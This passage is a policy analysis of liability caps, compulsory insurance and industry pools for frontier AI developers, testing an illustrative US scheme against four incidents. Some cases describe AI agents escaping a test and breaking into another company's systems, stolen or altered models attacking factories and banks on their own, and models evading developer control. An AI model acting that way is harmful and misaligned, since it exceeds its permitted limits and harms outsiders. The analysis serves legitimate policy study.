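Trout's first paper calls for a cap well above the developer's assets, with insurance to cover the difference. This would be hard to apply to the largest developers if, as his later article estimates, a company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay a $20 billion judgment without insurance. The article found that Anthropic and OpenAI might not be able to, but both have since grown much larger. The article put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion. In August 2026 Reuters, citing a source, reported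 that it had passed $65 billion. In September Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $300 billion in March 2025. A catastrophe might destroy much of that value, but both companies could probably raise far more money than before.

Insurers could not cover a cap well above the assets of companies this large, and a cap they could cover would be well below what the companies could pay.

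Suppose a precaution would reduce the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss by one in a thousand, which makes it worth $100 million a year to society. The table shows how much the precaution would save two strictly liable developers if the insurer can see it and lowers the premium accordingly.

| Developer's assets | No cap and no insurance | $20 billion cap, fully insured |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 million | $20 million |
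| $300 billion | $100 million | $20 million |

The capped scheme makes the small developer willing to pay four times as much for the precaution, but the large developer only a fifth as much.

Trout answers that safety spending does not respond much to liability once the sums are very large. He supposes that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If he is right, a cap does little harm, but the case for his scheme then depends on what insurers would require developers to do, because liability itself does little good.

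A legislature can avoid the problem by capping only the insurer's liability and leaving the developer liable for the rest. The tanker conventions do this when a shipowner loses its own cap.

### Whether insurers would inspect or merely exclude

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sets out two conditions for insurance to reduce harm. First, companies must have some reason to take too little care when uninsured, because otherwise the insurer has nothing to correct. Second, the insurer must improve their behaviour enough to outweigh the carelessness that insurance causes by giving them less to lose from an accident.

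The evidence comes mostly from case studies of other industries. Insurers seem to do best when they specialise in one industry, when their customers own them, and when each policy is large enough to justify an inspection. They do worse when harm takes decades to appear, when the law is unsettled, or when criminals cause the losses. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent small spills sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for catastrophic spills, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced those spills.

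Some insurers have reduced lawsuits without reducing harm. Employers' insurers have coached managers on avoiding discrimination lawsuits rather than on avoiding discrimination. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging findings about a breach hidden. Strict liability weakens the incentive to do this, because liability no longer depends on evidence of carelessness.

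Trout finds that insurance could do a lot to make frontier developers more careful about catastrophes. Developers are racing for market share, their safety research also benefits their rivals, and one company's disaster could ruin the reputation of all. Founders of start-ups also tend to be overconfident. These reasons now matter more to his argument than developers' inability to pay. He cites reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which about 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This is reasonable evidence that developers do too little about safety, but it doesn't show that an insurer would make them do more.

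According to Trout, whether insurers inspect or exclude depends on how the legislature writes the insurance requirement.

| | Requirement likely to fail | Requirement Trout prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and users of AI | A few frontier developers |
| Amount | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Risks | Mostly small accidents, with exclusions allowed | Named catastrophes, with no exclusions for them |
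| Who may insure them | Anyone, including captives | Only highly rated insurers, and no captives |

Under the first requirement, insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes and learn about other risks only as claims came in. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives. Under the second, an insurer could not exclude catastrophes, so it would need to understand the risk before one happened. It would probably also be the only insurer in the market, with no rivals to copy its research or win customers by inspecting less.

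Private insurers would probably not volunteer for this, so Trout wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If developers refused, the government could force insurers into a joint association to provide the cover.

The mutual is the more promising of the two, because developers' own engineers could help it judge the risks. But nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions, so one could tell another about a fault without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and have commercial reasons to keep their test results secret. Trout also notes that nuclear operators already faced the threat of retrospective premiums but did not set up INPO until after Three Mile Island.

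The insurer would also have a great deal of power, since a developer without cover could not legally operate. If the leading developers owned the insurer, they could set terms that kept new competitors out. A government would need to supervise the insurer's decisions as well as its finances.

### Rival proposals

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes the main case for uncapped strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nobody could pay for the worst disasters, so Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm of a kind associated with such a disaster. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money.

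Suppose a model creates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $10 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $10 billion a year. Suppose also that a related accident happens about once in ten years and does $100 million of damage. To make the developer bear the whole expected loss from the disaster, a court would have to add $100 billion to the award for each accident. If the jury thought the chance of disaster was one in 100,000, the court would need to add only $1 billion.

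Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four objections. First, such damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Second, courts might find few accidents that are associated with uninsurable disasters. Third, courts' estimates would vary widely. Fourth, developers might respond by hiring better lawyers instead of improving safety. The example supports the first and third objections. The award is a thousand times the actual damage, whereas the US Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation (this needs checking). The second objection is awkward for Trout, because his own scheme needs someone to recognise near misses.

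Weil would also have insurance pay only after the developer had used up its own assets. That is a good idea for any scheme, since the developer then risks its own money first.

**The government as insurer.** In the same paper, Trout proposes that developers who use more than a certain amount of computing power pay the government a fee for each training run. Officials would estimate the harm various disasters would do, then survey experts, including the developers, on how likely each disaster is.

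The survey would reward answers that are more common than respondents predicted. For example, if respondents predict that 20% of the group will put the chance of some disaster above 1%, but 35% do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy for each expert who expects most others to be honest. Developers would still gain from understating the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee. The fees would help fund safety research, and projects that more developers contributed to would get more public money.

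This avoids the need for a private market, but an honest estimate can still be wrong. Trout also criticises the old nuclear indemnity fees for depending only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run it more safely. His own fee would depend on computing power, and his sample survey question is about a model of a given size. Unless the survey also covered each developer's safeguards, the fee would have much the same weakness. If a disaster destroyed the government too, nobody would be left to pay claims, so the fee for that risk would be purely a tax on it.

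A law review article, *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, would apply the Price-Anderson approach more widely, including to AI in healthcare and self-driving vehicles. The case for government money is weaker for those uses, since private insurers already cover doctors and cars.

Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body certify developers' safety practices, with a liability cap to encourage developers to take part. They cite the Price-Anderson Act as a model, but reactor owners cannot opt out of that Act, and its cap does not depend on the quality of their safety practices. The SAFETY Act is a closer precedent, but it is discouraging because a seller whose insurance lapses keeps its cap on products it has already sold. Capping liability only for certified developers would reward care more directly than capping it for everyone, if the certifier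 could recognise care. Certification would not compensate victims unless developers also had to hold insurance.

The same paper gives a good argument for relying on ordinary negligence law instead of a special scheme. In a 1932 case, an American court held a tugboat's owner liable for not having a working radio, even though most tugs lacked one, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo at risk. Courts can therefore demand more care than an industry usually takes. Voluntary standards, such as NIST's AI risk framework, can influence how much care courts demand without any new law. In Shavell's model, negligence liability can also make a thinly funded company careful when strict liability would not.

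This approach could match Trout's on prevention if courts were good at judging AI safety. But the value of another month of testing is much harder to establish than the cost of a radio, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Negligence law also does not compensate people harmed by a careful developer, or set money aside for those harmed by a careless one. Kierans and colleagues do not think it is enough, and want developers to document their safety work much more thoroughly.

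### How frontier models differ from reactors

A reactor stays in one place, so an insurer can inspect it and count the people who live nearby. A model can run as thousands of copies at once, and theft or an open release can put copies beyond the reach of its developer, insurer and regulator. Every copy may have the same flaw, which could injure people in many countries on the same day. But a developer can correct or withdraw every copy on its own servers within hours, which no reactor maker can do.

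An industry pool works best if the other members are still earning money after one has an accident. Nuclear operators do not fully meet that condition, since Japan shut down nearly all of its reactors for several years after Fukushima. Frontier AI developers might fall further short of it, because they use similar methods, so a weakness in one company's models may also exist in another's.

Engineers understood the basic hazard of a reactor before insurers covered it, and a reactor's design changes slowly. This stability, aashishreddy argues, let nuclear insurers model the risk. A frontier developer may release several models in a year, each with new capabilities, so an inspection in January may reveal little about the product on sale in June. Kierans and colleagues point out that developers may also use their most capable systems internally for long periods. An insurer that assessed systems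 only at public release would miss some of the risk.

Frontier AI has no licensing regulator, which is probably the difference that matters most to anyone drafting a law. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, no company could run a reactor without a federal licence, so the government could require insurance as a condition. No American agency licenses frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act would license only their auditors. A legislature that copied only the nuclear liability rules would have no ready way to stop an uninsured developer from training its next model.

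## A worked scheme for a frontier AI developer, tested on four cases

The illustrative scheme below is a payment bargain for the United States, with strict liability up to a cap. Its trigger comes from the FRONTIER Act. Nobody has a reliable estimate of what an AI catastrophe would cost, so the $15 billion limit roughly matches the nuclear pool instead, to make comparison easy.

### The terms

| Decision | Illustrative term |
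|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from one incident |
| Liable party | The company that trained the model |
| Standard | Strict liability, except for harm from armed conflict |
| Limit | A liability cap of $15 billion per incident |
| Security | $500 million of insurance, then retrospective premiums from five developers |
| Conditions | A published safety framework, outside assessments and prompt incident reports |
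| Forfeiture | Gross negligence, deceit, lapsed insurance, or failure to report or help contain an incident |
| Claims process | Decision-makers whom a court appoints, with interim payments |
| Payer above the limit | The developer if it has forfeited its cap, otherwise nobody unless Congress votes the money |

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill uses these thresholds to define a catastrophic risk, so a drafter would have to adapt them to harm that has already happened. The bill covers only "foreseeable" risks. That word should go, because a developer could use it to argue that nobody would have predicted the accident, which is a negligence defence under another name. The model must also have done at least one of these things:

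- given help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Property includes intangible property but not a fall in a company's share price. The bill is unclear on whether lost trading income counts. The scheme would leave lost trading income out of the $1 billion test, because it takes so long to measure, but would compensate for it once an incident had passed the test.

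Illinois legislators chose the same numbers for SB 315, according to CBS News' *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*. WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that the state's governor signed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The act may be the final form of SB 315, but this needs checking.

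Victims could sue only the developer, which could then recover money from a grossly careless customer or from anyone who intended the harm. If several developers' models contributed, each developer would be liable for the whole claim, and they would divide the cost among themselves.

The statute has to specify that the company that trained a model stays liable after other people alter it, unless another member of the pool made the changes. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run towards a modified model's computing total, so a hobbyist who adjusts a downloaded frontier model might count as its "frontier developer". If the hobbyist were the only liable party, victims would get almost nothing.

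The insurance requirement also needs enforcement. The FRONTIER Act would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without filing a yearly disclosure statement with the Commerce Department, and a drafter could add proof of insurance to that filing. But the fine for not filing is only $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. At the prices insurers have suggested, $500 million of cover might cost $30 million to $50 million a year, so a developer could save money by going uninsured and paying the fine. The bill should state that its general penalty of up to $1 million a day and the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction also apply to an uninsured developer.

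The conditions would cover models that a developer uses only internally, as well as released ones. A developer that had not substantially met them when an incident began would have no liability cap. Gross negligence by any employee or contractor would also remove the cap, even if nobody had recognised the danger. The responsible developer could then owe more, but its insurer and the other members of the pool would owe the same as before.

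A federal court would have sixty days to decide whether an incident had probably met the trigger. Adding up $1 billion of losses may take much longer, so the insurer would start interim payments once the court found that the trigger had probably been met. If the losses turned out to be less than $1 billion, the insurer could recover the money from the developer but not from victims. People would have three years to claim after discovering their injury. The court would presume that a model contributed to the harm if the developer's records showed that the model gave substantial help, or if the developer had destroyed the records.

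### What five developers would owe

Suppose the pool's members are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The insurance leaves $14.5 billion of the limit uncovered, so each member would have to pledge a retrospective premium of up to $2.9 billion.

| Damage | Insurer pays | Each developer pays | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
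| $10 billion | $500 million | $1.9 billion | Nothing |
| $200 billion | $500 million | $2.9 billion | $185 billion |

Victims of the $200 billion catastrophe would receive 7.5% of their losses.

The pledge is about eighteen times the $158 million that an American nuclear owner could owe for each reactor, so a company with eighteen reactors already faces nearly the same bill. AI developers would have to pay at once, rather than over seven years as nuclear owners can, because their finances can change quickly.

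A fairer comparison is with revenue:

| Company | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Has the company confirmed it? | Days of revenue needed to pay $2.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17 billion | Yes | 16 |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | No | 27 |
| SpaceX | $14.6 billion | Yes | 18 |
| SpaceX, AI business only | $7.6 billion | Yes | 35 |

Anthropic's figure comes from its filing for a share sale, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). SpaceX announced its own results, covered in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Khaleej Times, 2026) and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). OpenAI's figure comes from an unnamed person, and the company declined to comment, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), which also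 notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a somewhat higher rate for the autumn, also without confirmation from the company. Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta are larger, with 2024 revenue of about $350 billion and $165 billion (these older figures need checking).

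Nuclear owners owe more by this measure. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor runs 90% of the time and sells its electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour, it earns about $315 million a year, so its retrospective premium equals six months' revenue. At the rate in the table, six months' revenue would be $34 billion for Anthropic and $20 billion for OpenAI. A legislature could therefore ask these companies for far more than $2.9 billion.

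Revenue is not spare money, though, and Anthropic made a small operating loss in the third quarter. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) also reports $70.7 billion of purchase commitments and leases falling due in the year to September 2027. Still, a commentator's reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), puts the money on hand at $131 billion, so the company could pay $2.9 billion with about 2% of it.

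This cash would matter most if the developer forfeited its cap. A company with $131 billion could pay its $2.9 billion share and then, at most, another $128 billion towards the $185 billion gap. That assumes it had no other creditors, which is unrealistic for a company with such large commitments.

A pool of five developers is also fragile. If one failed to pay, the fund would lose 19% of its money, whereas the nuclear fund would lose about 1% if an owner failed to pay for one reactor. Regulators should therefore require a letter of credit or money in escrow from any member whose finances look weak.

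### Whether rivals would pay for one another

If each developer has a 1% chance a year of an accident that exhausts the fund, each would pay $145 million a year on average, including $116 million for its rivals' accidents.

Equal shares also weaken the incentive to be careful. If one member halved its own risk, it would save the pool $72.5 million a year but save itself only $14.5 million. A better rule would make the developer that caused the accident pay the first $5 billion above the insurance. After a $10 billion accident, that developer would pay $5 billion and the other four would pay $1.125 billion each, instead of the $1.9 billion each would owe under equal shares. Halving its risk would then save a member $25 million a year. Rivals would probably also find this rule easier to accept.

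Frontier AI developers are still unlikely to form a pool voluntarily because they disagree about liability, so membership would have to be compulsory. OpenAI supported SB 3444, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*.

Equal shares could also keep out new competitors. For a company that had just reached the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $5 billion in revenue over three years, a $2.9 billion pledge would equal about 21 months' revenue. The shares should instead depend on something like revenue or computing power, even though neither measures how dangerous a developer's models are.

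A single event could easily affect several members of the pool. SpaceX earns most of its AI revenue by renting data centres to other companies, including Anthropic and Google, according to Khaleej Times. A thief who broke into one of those data centres might be able to steal models from two or three members. If the government then suspended Anthropic's models, Anthropic might struggle to pay its rent, and SpaceX would lose income just as its own retrospective premium fell due.

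The statute would also have to define what counts as one incident. If two stolen models each did $15 billion of damage, treating the attacks as separate incidents would provide $30 billion of cover and cost each member $5.8 billion, while treating them as one would leave half the losses uncovered. A workable rule might count attacks as one incident only if the same people or the same running system carried them out, but lawyers would still argue over it.

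### The four cases

Suppose that in each case the developer was careless at worst, and that it published the documents SB 3444 requires.

| Case | Illustrative scheme | Negligence law | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user makes a biological weapon with a model's help and kills or seriously injures 80 people | Pays, unless the help was publicly available | A difficult claim | No immunity, because there are fewer than 100 victims |
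| An agent under test breaks into another company's systems and does $20 million of damage | Does not apply | A fairly good claim | No immunity |
| A stolen model carries out a cyberattack on its own and does $5 billion of damage | Pays | Difficult unless security was plainly poor | Immunity |
| Other people alter an open-weight model, which then steals $4 billion on its own | Pays | A very difficult claim | Probably immunity |

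### A user who causes mass harm

Under the scheme, the 80 victims would not have to show that the developer's safeguards were poor. If each claim were worth $5 million, the insurer would pay the full $400 million and the developer's rivals would owe nothing.

The hardest argument would be over the information the model gave the user. The FRONTIER Act excludes information that is available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer could search the scientific literature for each answer and claim that the user might have found it there. But a model may be dangerous because it collects scattered facts and shows how they fit together. The scheme should make the developer prove that the help as a whole was publicly available.

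In a negligence case, the victims would have to prove that a reasonable developer would have detected or refused the requests. The developer would reply that the user's crime was the real cause. A court might reject that argument if the developer had tested for this kind of misuse, since the crime would then have been foreseeable.

SB 3444 would not protect the developer in this case, but it would if the attack had killed or seriously injured 120 people. Those victims would receive $5 million each under the scheme, or $600 million in total, but nothing from a careless developer under SB 3444.

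The scheme would not apply if a user killed people with a gun. Florida prosecutors are investigating whether ChatGPT helped a student accused of killing two people at Florida State University. The state's attorney general says ChatGPT answered questions about what type of gun to use and where to find the most students, according to CBS News. Two deaths are far below the scheme's threshold, but even sixty would not trigger it, because guns are not on its list of weapons and a person was in control throughout. SB 3444 has the same limitation, so under either the victims would have to rely on ordinary tort law.

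### An agent under test that enters another company's systems

This case resembles the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which began during an internal evaluation at OpenAI. The $20 million loss is invented.

The illustrative scheme would give Hugging Face nothing, because the damage is far below $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act classes a loss of control over a model as a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report within 72 hours, but reporting does not compensate anyone. Trout's proposal would cover the breach if it could easily have become a catastrophe, and Hugging Face would then have to prove how much worse it might have been.

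Negligence law works better here than in the other cases because the developer designed the test, ran the agent and holds the records, and no criminal came between its decisions and the harm. Hugging Face would have to show that a reasonable developer would have isolated the test more securely, and the developer's public account of the breach would help it do so.

Hugging Face's main problem might be that courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. Much of the cost of a breach falls into this category, including staff time, outside investigators and lost business. Hugging Face could also sue for trespass to its computers, but that claim generally requires an intentional act, and it is unclear whether a court would treat an agent's intrusion as the developer's intentional act.

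SB 3444 would not block any of these claims, since the harm is too small. If the same breach had done $2 billion of damage, the developer's immunity would depend partly on whether it had followed its safety protocol before release. But the Illinois bill does not require a protocol to cover keeping agents confined during tests, so a developer that promised nothing about confinement could let an agent escape without breaking its protocol.

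The scheme would handle the $2 billion version much better. The insurer would pay $500 million, and each of the five developers would pay $300 million. Hugging Face would not have to prove anything about the test.

### Stolen model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Suppose a thief steals them and, a year later, sets the model to autonomously attack factories, causing $5 billion in damage.

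The developer would be strictly liable under the scheme even though it was the victim of a crime, because only the developer could have protected the weights. The factories had no say in how it stored them. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk explicitly covers a developer's "storage" of a model. The insurer would pay $500 million and each member $900 million.

Victims might struggle to prove which model was used to attack them. The thief would have run it on private computers, so the developer would have no record of the attack, and the presumption based on its records would not help the victims. Investigators might identify the model from copies left on the factories' systems or from the way it behaved. If they could not, the scheme could not charge any developer for the harm.

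The scheme also needs an end date. A stolen model might still be in use many years later, when its developer may have closed. It would help to require the insurance policy in force at the time of the theft to cover later attacks, but insurers will want a time limit, perhaps ten years.

In a negligence case, the victims would need to show that the developer's security was unreasonably weak and that better security would have stopped this thief. They would have a strong case if the developer had left the weights on an unprotected server, and a weak one if a foreign intelligence service had spent a year breaking in.

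SB 3444 would protect the developer even if its security had been careless. The protocol has to explain how the developer secures "unreleased" weights, but the developer need not follow the protocol after release, even though the weights of a model sold as an online service remain just as secret and valuable. Oddly, the immunity would probably not apply if the thief had directed the cyberattack in person.

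### An open-weight model that others alter

In the last case, a developer publishes a model's weights. Strangers remove its safeguards and combine it with another model, and the combined system steals $4 billion from bank accounts without human direction.

The original developer would owe compensation under the scheme. The insurer would pay $500 million and each member would pay $700 million. If the second model came from another member, both developers would be liable and would have to agree how much each had contributed.

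Compulsory insurance would add to the pressure that strict liability puts on developers not to release models openly. Insurers could not monitor or withdraw released copies, so they might charge a prohibitive premium or refuse cover, which would amount to a ban on open release. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing a model's weights can count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A legislature could use that assessment, rather than insurers' decisions, to determine which models are too dangerous to release, and let the government share the cost of insuring the rest.

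The Act also lets the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders cover altered versions of a model. Such an order could stop companies that know about it from using those versions, but it cannot delete copies on computers abroad.

Negligence law would give the banks very little. They would have to prove that publishing the weights was careless, and the developer would blame the alteration and the theft that followed. The banks could strengthen their case by proving that the developer's own tests had shown the safeguards were easy to remove. The people who altered the model may be easier to blame, but they may be impossible to find and are unlikely to have $4 billion.

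The Illinois bill SB 3444 would probably protect the original developer. It requires the developer's protocol to describe how it will monitor for critical harm only "to the extent that" the developer deploys the model itself. A company that only publishes weights could therefore say less about monitoring than one that keeps control of its model.

If the original developer was a foreign company outside the pool, the scheme would not compensate the banks. The pool could cover such cases, much as some countries make motor insurers pay for accidents that uninsured drivers cause. American developers would object to the pool paying for a competitor that had contributed nothing to it.

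### Harm below the trigger

The scheme's largest gap is that it does nothing for victims of smaller incidents. If an attack kills or seriously injures 50 people, their families must prove negligence, but with one more victim, all of them can claim without proving fault. Near the threshold, claimants would have a strong reason to exaggerate their losses, and the developer would have an equally strong reason to dispute them.

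The single-incident rule also excludes harm that is large only in total. If 300,000 people are each defrauded of $5,000 in separate conversations with a model, they lose $1.5 billion, but no single incident comes close to the trigger. Each of the chatbot suicide cases also falls far below it. Harms like these are the most likely to reach a court in the next few years, because they don't require a dramatic failure.

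Lowering the trigger would not solve the problem. Rivals should not have to contribute every time a chatbot gives someone bad advice, and a developer has less control over what a customer does with its model than over its own experiments. Legislators could at least state plainly that ordinary tort claims survive below the trigger and that compliance with the scheme is not a complete defence.

They could also make developers strictly liable, without a threshold or a cap, when an agent escapes from an internal test. The developer chooses when to run the test and how to isolate it, while the outsiders whose systems the agent enters have not agreed to the test. The cost should be manageable, since on the reported figures OpenAI earns $20 million in less than five hours. Hugging Face would recover its losses, including financial ones if the statute covered them. Developers would also have a reason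 to improve their test environments before an escape did $2 billion of damage.

### A checklist for any safe harbour bill

- **Starting point.** What could victims recover today, and how much of that would the bill take away?
- **Trigger.** Does the developer's liability fall when the harm gets larger? Can the trigger be met by many small injuries, or only by a single incident?
- **Liable party.** Can victims identify whom to sue, including after a theft or an alteration by strangers?
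- **Standard.** Must victims prove fault, and can they get the evidence?
- **Limit.** Is the cap below what the developer could pay anyway? If so, what replaces the lost incentive to be careful?
- **Security.** Does someone other than the developer hold the money, and must they pay if the developer goes bankrupt?
- **Conditions.** Do the duties continue after release and cover internal use? Who checks, and who chooses the checker?
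- **Forfeiture.** Whose misconduct removes the protection, and could a victim realistically prove it?
- **Claims.** Who decides, how soon must they pay, and what happens if they miss the deadline?
- **Losses above the limit.** Has anyone legally promised to pay them, or would victims need a vote in Congress?
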